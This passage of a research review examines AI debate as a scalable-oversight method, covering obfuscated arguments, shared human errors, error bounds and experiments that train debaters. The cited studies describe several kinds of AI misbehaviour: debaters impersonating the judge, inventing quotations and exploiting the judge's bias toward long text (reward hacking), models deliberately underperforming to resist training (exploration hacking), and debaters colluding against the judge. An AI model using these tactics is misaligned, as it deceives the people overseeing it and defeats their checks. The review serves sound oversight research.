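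People could also carry out the procedure once themselves and get the right result at least two thirds of the time. With the published numbers, a challenged debate saves human effort only if the procedure contains more than about 20 million judgments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that about 3.3 million judgments would give the judge the same accuracy. The theorem shows that the human effort need not grow with T, but its constants are far from practical.

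Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz condition excludes little of value. When a population answers a yes-or-no question, a few wrong answers hardly change the average, but a single one changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the odd-or-even result is right only 57% of the time. They consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic this sensitive to errors.

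The case of an argument in which every step must hold is harder to dismiss, because many ordinary arguments have this form. One remedy is to add redundancy to the procedure. In a 1,000-step argument, having a panel of 11 people vote on each step reduces K from at least 380 to about 6. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar condition on arguments, called stability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also checked the noisy theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of queries each party makes, but not memory or other computing time. The formalization uses different constants, and it takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't cover the debaters' method for generating them. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, described the theorem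 as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step".

### Questions that depend on learned intuition

The honest debater's efficiency depends on T, the length of a procedure that people could check. For some questions, T may be enormous even though an AI system can answer them quickly. For example, a language model that has seen a phrase in thousands of contexts might correctly judge that it is slightly insulting in a translation. To justify this in steps that a person could check, the model might have to go through all those contexts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where the checkable procedure is about as long as the model's entire training data, while the model's shortcut takes far fewer steps.

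A checkable version should always exist in principle, because human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, and under a common assumption in computer science, one can simulate the other with a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be far too much. If a model takes 10,000 steps, Alice has to write out 100 million steps if the checkable version takes the square of that number, and a trillion if it takes the cube.

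A natural solution is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can evaluate, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. In a two-stage debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, she expands it, and Bob picks a step from the expansion for the judge to check. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of the million in the full version.

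This works if Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps to pick. But Alice can include steps that neither debater can evaluate, and answer them so that exactly one is wrong. Bob then has to expand them all, which again takes a million steps. Obfuscation returns as soon as the debate relies on steps that people can't check directly. The argument that RSA-2048 is prime can take this form by dividing the possible factors into many ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor.

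The 2024 post describes a way for Bob to expose such a bluff. He multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If she claims that a range contains no factor when he knows it does, he can prove her wrong. This requires Bob to create problems that look just like the original but have a known answer, and for some cryptographic puzzles that is as hard as solving them. One reader objected that Alice could answer that she doesn't know. The researchers conceded that this would count against her only if the two problems were known to be similarly hard, and that they didn't know how to formalise this. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which takes a different approach.

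It is unclear how many practically important questions the restriction excludes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it a key limitation, but they say the questions it allows are arguably the most important ones for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and gives a long argument that the plan will work. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, believed that many important decisions have no justification small enough to search. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances that researchers can identify, since the chance of error has to be spread over many steps. The commenter also thought that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" would be a central kind of argument, which is the kind that doubly-efficient debate handles worst.

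The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, even though people are involved in order to provide those judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### Errors that people share

The noisy version allows for human error only as variation in people's answers. Suppose 70% of people overlook the same statistical mistake at one step of an argument. If Alice wants the argument to pass, she can truthfully state that 70% of people will approve this step. Bob knows the step is wrong, but if he challenges her figure, the judge's survey will confirm it. If Alice gave the much lower figure the step deserves, Bob could challenge it and win. Training would therefore reward both debaters for predicting the mistake instead of correcting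 it. Asking more people would only measure the 70% more precisely, and a majority vote of 11 people would pass the bad step 92% of the time.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because the theorem defines the correct answer as the one the procedure reaches with actual human judgments. The Lipschitz condition doesn't prevent this kind of error either, because it limits the effect of small changes to many probabilities, and this is a large change to one. If nobody should approve the step, the human probability is off by 70 percentage points, and for any K above about 1.4 the condition allows the result to change completely. An argument with a single essential step would also fail the robustness test that Chen and colleagues set for their single-prover protocols.

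Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large computation and separates two questions about its safety. The first is whether the full computation would be safe if people carried it out, even with small disturbances. The second is whether training with debate produces something close to that computation. If people are systematically biased, the full computation can be unsafe no matter how closely training approximates it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

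In the 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a rule that could handle some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob may mark questions as unreliable, up to a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

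This protects soundness but weakens completeness. If a true claim depends on one human judgment, Bob can mark that question and defeat the claim. A reader of the post pointed out that Bob might be able to block whole topics this way. All the questions about one drug, for example, might make up far less than 1% of the questions that people could be asked. With ε at 1%, Bob could mark every one of them and win any debate about the drug. The reader asked whether this assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question under debate. In the version that Irving sketches for language models, he does. A copy of Bob, saved after the question is known, decides which human answers to reject, and the judge tests it on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

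Choosing ε is also difficult because many of the questions have no known right answer to compare with people's answers. One suggestion in the discussion was to estimate ε by giving some questions to larger and more expert teams. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. The person who proposed this second method acknowledged that it bases ε on what is competitive rather than on what is safe.

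The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose what to ask them. A dishonest Alice gains most by building her argument from questions on which people reliably make the mistake she needs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation shifts errors towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can see which questions come up by running the trained debaters, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

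## Bounds on the share of questions judged wrongly

A per-question bound fails if a wrong answer reliably wins on even one question. A distributional bound can still hold if such questions are rare under the distribution μ, which could be the distribution of questions a developer uses for training.

Training gives little reason to expect a stronger guarantee than a bound on the share of questions judged wrongly, because the debaters' reward is an average over sampled questions. A debater loses almost no reward by playing badly on a kind of question that comes up once in a million debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions from the distribution μ correctly at every equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy.

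Lechner and colleagues give another reason to think in terms of distributions. They doubt that any AI system will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which have no known efficient general solution. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, they argue that it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. Similarly, a debater could be reliable on the questions that arise in practice but not on every possible question.

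### Wrong answers and missing answers

In their survey, Bogdanov and Trevisan call an algorithm heuristic if it is wrong on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and errorless if it is never wrong but may give no answer on up to a fraction δ. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still uses both definitions.

Suppose δ is 2% and there are 1,000 questions. A heuristic algorithm can get 20 wrong, and the user doesn't know which 20. An errorless algorithm leaves 20 unanswered, and the user can take those to an expert. A user who needs a yes or no to every question can toss a coin for the unanswered 20, which gives about ten wrong answers. Turning a heuristic algorithm into an errorless one is not as simple, because nothing marks the wrong answers.

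One way to get an errorless algorithm is to take a slow algorithm that is always right and stop it when it runs too long. Similarly, the judge in doubly-efficient debate can decline to give a verdict whenever the procedure is too long for Alice to write out within a set limit. The per-question bound still applies to all other questions. If 3% of questions need a longer procedure, the system declines on 3%. A dishonest Alice can pretend that more questions need one, but this only makes the system less useful.

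When the debate involves chance, the definition needs two conditions. The probability of a wrong verdict must be at most 1/4 on every question, and the probability of no verdict must be below 1/4 on all but a fraction δ of questions. The developer then runs each debate many times, declines if more than a third of the runs end without a verdict, and otherwise follows the majority of verdicts. This works because wrong verdicts make up at most about a quarter of the runs, so if at least two thirds of the runs give a verdict, right verdicts make up at least about 5/12 of the runs and are the majority.

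Abstention also has a practical advantage, because a developer who knows none of the right answers can still measure how often the judge abstains. The claim that the judge is almost never wrong when it does decide still needs a proof.

Obfuscated arguments make such a proof difficult. The judge can't tell them from sound arguments that a dishonest critic is attacking, and can avoid errors only by declining to rule in both cases. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims, even if her answer is right. Such a loss is better treated as a missing verdict than as evidence for the opposite answer.

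A language model's verdict is a poor substitute for a proof. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses one model's verdicts to decide which of another model's answers to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verdicts were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper attributes this to the verifying model's lack of the necessary knowledge.

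### Models that prove their answers

A model that is reliable only on average can still come with a guarantee for each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove that the answer is correct to a verification algorithm, which queries the model repeatedly and accepts or rejects the answer.

The guarantee has two parts:

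- *Soundness, for every question:* whatever the model does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.
- *Verifiability, on average:* for a question drawn from μ, the model gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β.

Together these imply that the model is right on at least a fraction β − s of questions, or at least 94% if β is 95% and s is 1%. More importantly, someone with a single high-stakes question can run the verifier on the model's answer. If the verifier rejects it, they can ask again or find a better model. Rejection is abstention in the errorless sense, since poor training leads to more rejections rather than more accepted errors.

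As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such proofs can be very short. To prove that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, we only need to check that 12 divides both and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. The equation implies that any number that divides both 84 and 60 also divides 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12.

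This approach depends on a verifier that people have written by hand for one task and proved sound. The verifier's soundness doesn't depend on training, μ or a second model. Debate has no such verifier, because its judge relies on Bob, and what he can expose depends on what he has learned. The judge is also a person or a model of one, whereas classical theory, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols involve human judgment and are sound for every question, but only under conditions on the computation or the human answers.

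### Debaters choose the subclaims

In a recursive debate, the verdict depends on the subclaim where the debate ends. Alice decides how to split each claim, so the distribution μ doesn't determine which subclaims come up. Even if every question in μ is easy, a dishonest Alice can split it into subclaims that Bob can't evaluate. If Lechner and colleagues are right that competence comes from familiar cases, Bob may be especially weak on subclaims that nobody would meet outside a debate.

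The same problem affects the judge. UK AISI's safety case assumes that human input is good. This assumption has to hold for the questions that debaters put to people, and training changes which questions those are.

Success on one distribution of subclaims carries over to another under a condition from average-case complexity that Bogdanov and Trevisan call domination. Here, the condition is that no subclaim comes up in debates more than p times as often as in some reference distribution. If it holds, and Bob can handle all but a fraction δ of subclaims drawn from the reference distribution, then he fails on at most a fraction pδ of the subclaims he meets in debates. For example, if δ = 0.01% and p = 100, he fails on at most 1%.

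In a debate with several levels, the factors p from each level can multiply together. A factor of 10 at each of five levels gives 100,000, so keeping Bob's failures below 1% would require a δ of one in ten million. The rules of debate don't keep p small. If a subclaim has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution and Alice steers every debate to it, p is a million.

In the extreme case, the difference between average and worst case disappears. The survey presents a theorem by Levin, with a later proof by Li and Vitányi, about a distribution that favours inputs with short descriptions. Suppose an algorithm makes a mistake on some input of length n. The alphabetically first such input has a short description, "the first input of length n on which this algorithm is wrong", so it has a relatively high probability. An algorithm with a small enough error rate under this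 distribution can therefore be wrong on only finitely many inputs. Similarly, if Alice could always find Bob's first mistake, any average-case guarantee would be as demanding as a worst-case one. But finding that mistake may take an exponential search, which suggests trying to prove only that obfuscation is rare against an Alice with realistic computing power.

Such a proof could assume that Bob can solve, on average, every problem that an efficient process can generate. This assumption is far too strong, because cryptography relies on problems that are easy to generate and hard to solve. For example, Alice can multiply two large secret primes and let A be the statement that the smaller one ends in 1 or 3, which is true about half the time. She can use A to split a false claim in two, as in Barnes and Christiano's logical version of an obfuscated argument. She knows which part is false, but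 Bob can't tell without learning something about the primes. If she uses new primes at every split, he has to guess each time. If his guesses lead him to a true claim, Alice reveals the primes and proves the claim.

A judge could refuse to hear arguments about secret primes. A proof that obfuscation is rare might therefore assume that Alice is allowed only certain kinds of decomposition and that Bob can evaluate nearly all the resulting subclaims, or it might assume that training never leads Alice to the bad decompositions. Either assumption would need support from outside complexity theory.

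Hard subclaims can be a problem even if they are uncommon, because Alice can combine many subclaims into one that a few errors overturn, such as whether an odd number of them are true. The survey describes a general result of this kind by O'Donnell, which shows that if NP contains a problem that efficient algorithms must get wrong on a small but noticeable share of inputs, it also contains one on which they do little better than guessing.

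There appears to be no published proof that obfuscation is rare in debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that it is likely in some settings, because it arose unplanned in the experiments with human debaters. Their protocol and that of Li and colleagues make Alice lose if small errors could overturn her argument, so neither has to assume that obfuscated arguments are rare. Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might do better by using either Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice or the limits on Alice's computing power.

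### What an error-free test can establish

Without a proof, a developer can still test a debate system on questions with known answers. Suppose the developer draws n questions independently from μ and the judge makes no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. An error-free test of 300 questions supports a bound of 1%, and one of three million questions supports a bound of one in a million. If the judge makes one error, a bound of 1% requires about 470 questions.

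At ten minutes per answer, labelling three million questions would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people.

The test also gives little evidence about soundness if Alice is usually right. If she is wrong on 1% of questions, a sample of 300 contains about three wrong answers. A judge who accepts 60% of wrong answers would still reject all three 6% of the time. To show that fewer than 1% of her wrong answers win, the developer needs about 300 wrong answers, which requires about 30,000 questions. Telling Alice to defend wrong answers would produce them faster, but she may argue differently when told to lie than she would if she had learned to lie.

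A more basic difficulty is that debate is most needed on questions that people can't reliably answer, and those questions lack reliable labels. Developers can label programming problems by running the code, but they could also use those results as the training reward instead of using debate. For a question such as whether a research plan is safe, the best available label may be the judgment of another person with the same blind spots as the judge. Researchers can instead use questions that experts can answer and the judge can't. The bound then applies to questions of that kind, and extending it to questions no expert can answer requires a further assumption.

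### Why an average can hide a bad topic

A judge with an overall error rate of 1% could be wrong about every question on a topic that makes up 1% of the total. A result about prediction shows that, without further assumptions, better statistical methods can do little to rule this out.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that predict a range for an unknown number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Standard methods can ensure that, on average over all patients, 95% of the ranges contain the true value, without assuming anything about the data's distribution. But all the errors could fall on patients under 25. Ensuring 95% for every individual patient is impossible in general unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average, and therefore useless.

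A natural compromise is to require 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to do this is to make the ranges wide enough to be right for 99.5% of all patients. The errors then affect only 0.5% of patients, which is at most 5% of any such group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better than this if it has to work for every distribution and every possible group.

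By the same arithmetic, an overall error rate of 0.01% in debate is enough to keep the error rate below 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of questions. Establishing that overall rate with a test in which the judge makes no errors takes 30,000 labelled questions, compared with 300 for an overall rate of 1%. The impossibility theorem applies to ranges for numbers rather than to verdicts. But the judge's error rate on a given kind of question is a conditional average, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating conditional averages.

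The limits are much less severe if the developer lists the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible when the collection of groups is simple enough relative to the amount of data. For example, testing 300 questions each on medicine, law and software would reveal a judge who is always wrong about medicine, but could miss one who is always wrong about a single drug. Dishonest debaters could also learn to exploit a weakness that appears in all the listed topics, such as misjudging a type of statistical argument.

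### How accurate judges are with untrained debaters

Most experiments on debate between AI systems use models that haven't been trained to win debates. They measure the judge's accuracy against these models on particular sets of questions, so their results don't bound what a trained Alice could achieve.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answers, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. The result applies to questions where the judge lacks a text and the debaters can quote from it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly on these problems. This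 setting is closer to the one where debate is supposed to help, because the judge is less capable than the debaters but has the same information.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and a copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

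| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |

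The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, the result that matters most for soundness. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added almost no benefit.

Debate can fail to help even when the debater solves more problems than the judge, as the second row of the table shows. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less on its own once a critic took part. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The problems also all had automatically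 checkable answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the explanation holds elsewhere.

The newest measurements, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), include human judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, with three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

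Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single model argued for one of the statements, left accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several human judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic. These judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant.

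As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite significant at the 5% level.

Debate made human judges more accurate, but they were still often wrong. Single judges erred in 42% of cases after a debate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 100 pairs come from only ten topics, so they are weaker evidence about other topics than 100 independently chosen questions would be. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often, which suggests that letting judges abstain when unsure would lower the error rate on the questions they do decide.

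## Guarantees that depend on how training converges

A soundness theorem for debate shows that Bob has a strategy that exposes wrong answers, but not that a trained Bob follows it or that Alice learns to give right answers because of it. Similarly, in chess either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but this implies nothing about how well a particular program plays.

A guarantee for a trained system therefore also needs evidence that training brought the debaters close to optimal play, and a calculation of how many wrong answers can still occur when play is that close to optimal.

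### Equilibrium, regret and exploitability

Let u(a, b) be Alice's average reward, between 0 and 1, when she follows strategy a and Bob follows strategy b. Bob gets 1 − u(a, b). Strategies can include random choices. The reward that Alice secures with a strategy is what she gets against the Bob who is worst for her, and the value v of the game is the most she can secure with any strategy:

v = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>b</sub> u(a, b)

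Four more terms describe how well the debaters play:

- *Equilibrium:* neither debater can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.
- *Approximate equilibrium:* neither debater can gain more than ε this way.
- *Exploitability:* how far the reward that Alice's strategy secures falls short of the value, or v − min<sub>b</sub> u(a, b).
- *Regret:* how much more Alice would have earned over a series of debates, against the same Bobs, if she had used the best single strategy throughout. Dividing by the number of debates gives her average regret.

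The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.5 if a win scores 1 and a tie scores 0.5. A player who chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time averages only 0.375 against an opponent who always plays paper, so her exploitability is 0.125. She still averages 0.5 against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, so her score in that match doesn't reveal her weakness.

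In an approximate equilibrium, Alice's exploitability is at most 2ε. Her reward is at least v − ε, because otherwise she could gain more than ε by switching to a strategy that guarantees v. Bob can then lower that reward by at most another ε.

### From exploitability to wrong answers

Let V(x) be the value of the debate on question x. Suppose that Alice can secure at most V(x) − γ if she gives a wrong answer. The margin γ is the least amount by which a wrong answer lowers the payoff she can secure against a Bob who plays well.

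Suppose the trained Alice answers question x wrongly with probability q(x). Bob sees her answer before he replies, so the best Bob can respond to each answer separately. He holds her to at most V(x) − γ when she is wrong, and to at most V(x) when she is right. She therefore secures at most

q(x)(V(x) − γ) + (1 − q(x))V(x) = V(x) − γq(x),

which means that her exploitability on this question is at least γq(x). Averaged over all questions, her exploitability is at least γ times her rate of wrong answers. If her average exploitability is at most δ, she gives wrong answers with probability at most δ/γ.

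With exploitability δ = 0.01 and margin γ = 0.2, the bound is 5%. Each wrong answer incurs a loss of at least 0.2 and the average loss is at most 0.01, so at most one answer in 20 can be wrong. To reduce the bound to 0.1% with the same margin, training would have to reduce exploitability to 0.0002.

The bound applies to Alice's answers, not the judge's verdicts. This suits how developers would use the system, since it answers without a debate after training. But the bound is only distributional. If Alice plays perfectly on 95% of questions and is always wrong on the rest, and each wrong answer makes her exploitable by exactly 0.2, her average exploitability is only 0.01.

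The margin may also fail on some questions, including those Alice cannot answer correctly. If it fails on a fraction β of questions, her rate of wrong answers is at most β + δ/γ. With β = 3%, the bound in the example rises from 5% to 8%.

### The best opponent has to be efficient

The margin and the exploitability both depend on which Bobs count as possible opponents. In the obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, a Bob with unlimited computing power finds the false step, so the wrong answer guarantees Alice nothing and the margin can be as large as 1. But δ must then measure Alice's losses against this same Bob, and training does not reduce those losses, because it rewards her for beating the Bob she meets, who picks a step at random and nearly always loses.

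If only efficient Bobs count, the problem becomes the small margin. With a judge who accepts the argument whenever the examined step is correct, a right answer secures 1 and the wrong one 0.999, so the margin γ is 0.001. An exploitability of δ = 0.01 then gives a bound of δ/γ = 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would require an exploitability of 0.00005.

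The margin can even be negative. Suppose the honest argument contains a technical step that Bob always challenges and the judge wrongly rejects 4% of the time, while every step of the obfuscated argument looks simple. The right answer secures 0.96, which is 0.039 less than the wrong one. Alice's best strategy is to give the wrong answer, and better training makes her more likely to find it. If all questions are like this and δ = 0.01, the same derivation with right and wrong answers swapped shows that she gives right answers at most about 26% of the time.

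A convergence guarantee therefore needs a protocol that keeps the margin positive when both debaters are efficient. Prover-estimator debate is meant to do this.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

A learning method is no-regret if its average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. If both debaters use such a method, a standard result in game theory bounds their exploitability.

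Suppose that, after many rounds, each debater has an average regret of at most ε and Alice's average reward is r. Then no single strategy would have earned Alice more than r + ε per round against the strategies Bob played. A strategy that secures v would have earned her at least v per round, so v is at most r + ε. Similarly, no single strategy of Bob's would have held her average reward below r − ε. The average of Alice's strategies therefore secures at least r − ε, which is at least v − 2ε.

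The result concerns the average of Alice's strategies over all of training. To use this average, a developer would have to save every stage of the model and pick one at random for each question. Developers normally use the final model, which can be far more exploitable than the average. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to whatever beats the other's latest move, each player cycles through all three moves. Any single stage always loses to one particular move, so its exploitability is 0.5. Picking at random among the stages of a full cycle plays each move equally often, so its exploitability is 0. Some methods bring the final stage close to equilibrium, but only in certain classes of games.

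The known methods also can't run on a game as large as debate. For a game with n strategies, one standard algorithm keeps average regret below √(ln n / 2T) after T rounds. Suppose Bob writes a single reply of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. He has 10<sup>500</sup> possible replies, and the bound on his average regret falls to 0.005 after about 23 million rounds, which is enough for δ = 0.01 if Alice's regret is as low. That many rounds is feasible, but in each one the algorithm has to work out how well all 10<sup>500</sup> replies would have done and adjust a separate weight for each.

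A neural network instead produces a few replies and adjusts its parameters to make the better ones more likely. Each adjustment also changes its replies to other questions. The network can reach a point where no small adjustment helps, even though a very different strategy would do much better. The proof rules this out only for learners that weigh strategies directly. In its research agenda, UK AISI describes a more general gap. Researchers observe sudden jumps in capability and regular scaling laws but have no concise theory that predicts these from individual training updates.

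### Experiments that train the debaters

No convergence theorem covers large networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, with one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted.

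The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated itself, and training favoured speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the reward didn't use the right answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. However, showing the judge one consultant's case for each answer, with no replies between them, closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage may therefore have come from the judge seeing both sides rather than from refutation. The experiment assigned the sides, so it didn't measure how often a debater would choose to give a wrong answer.

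In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice chose her own answers to competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob criticised her solutions. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Two other training runs had no critic. One rewarded Alice according to the same judge's votes, and the other rewarded her for matching the known answer.

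| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The runs with and without a critic differed more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and the judge's written checks eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak through many more training steps. This matters because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

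At her best, Alice still got about 25% of the problems wrong. Most of these errors probably come from limited ability, since the model trained on known answers got about 23% wrong. A positive margin doesn't help on problems Alice can't solve.

The result also depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50–150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. When Bob always wins, right answers lose too. Rewards from the judge can't fall below zero, so if a right answer secures a reward of only 0.05, the margin is at most 0.05, and with δ = 0.01 the bound on wrong answers is no better than 20%. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default lead players to exploit the judge, unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that a short limit can keep Bob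 from explaining a subtle error.

The debates got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the standard judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

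Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Qwen3 model at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but Bob increasingly won with spurious objections. The reason for the different outcomes is unclear because the experiments used different models and training methods, and the Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems before training. Carro and colleagues regard preventing exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

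All of these tasks had known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments in subjective areas than in mathematics.

### How training can fall short

Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely only after the model has tried it and received a good reward. Suppose one line of questioning would expose Alice's errors, but Bob tries it in only one debate in a million. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that he never tries it. Both debaters' rewards level off and the run appears to have converged, even though Bob has a winning reply that he doesn't use.

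Bob can also fail to use what he knows. Kenton and colleagues trained him on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the known answers. He learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded him for labelling them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were noisy.

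A model might avoid exploring on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while performing as before on related tasks. The fine-tuning had taught them to do this, but the paper also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration when they know enough about their training. A Bob who suppressed exploration could keep certain objections out of training entirely.

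If Bob is too weak to notice a certain kind of mistake, Alice isn't penalized for making it. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train along with Alice gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. But training both players at once is less stable. The main debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate. The two players also shared one set of parameters, so learning in one role could interfere with the other.

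The debaters could also collude against the judge. For example, Bob could concede when Alice gives a wrong answer that he knows how to refute. This lowers his reward, so training discourages it as long as he sometimes tries refuting her. But when one model plays both roles, it might accept a lower reward as Bob to get its answers accepted as Alice. Equilibrium analysis doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each debater pursues its own reward.

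One experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to testing collusion. Using the weakened judge, they told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to argue for whichever verdict was wrong, so he was supposed to defend her mistakes. Training overrode Alice's instructions, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without them. Bob continued to make up errors in her solutions, and the judge's verdicts were less accurate. Kenton and colleagues call such prompts a relatively mild stress test, and they did not test models that had learned to misbehave in earlier training.

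### Measuring exploitability

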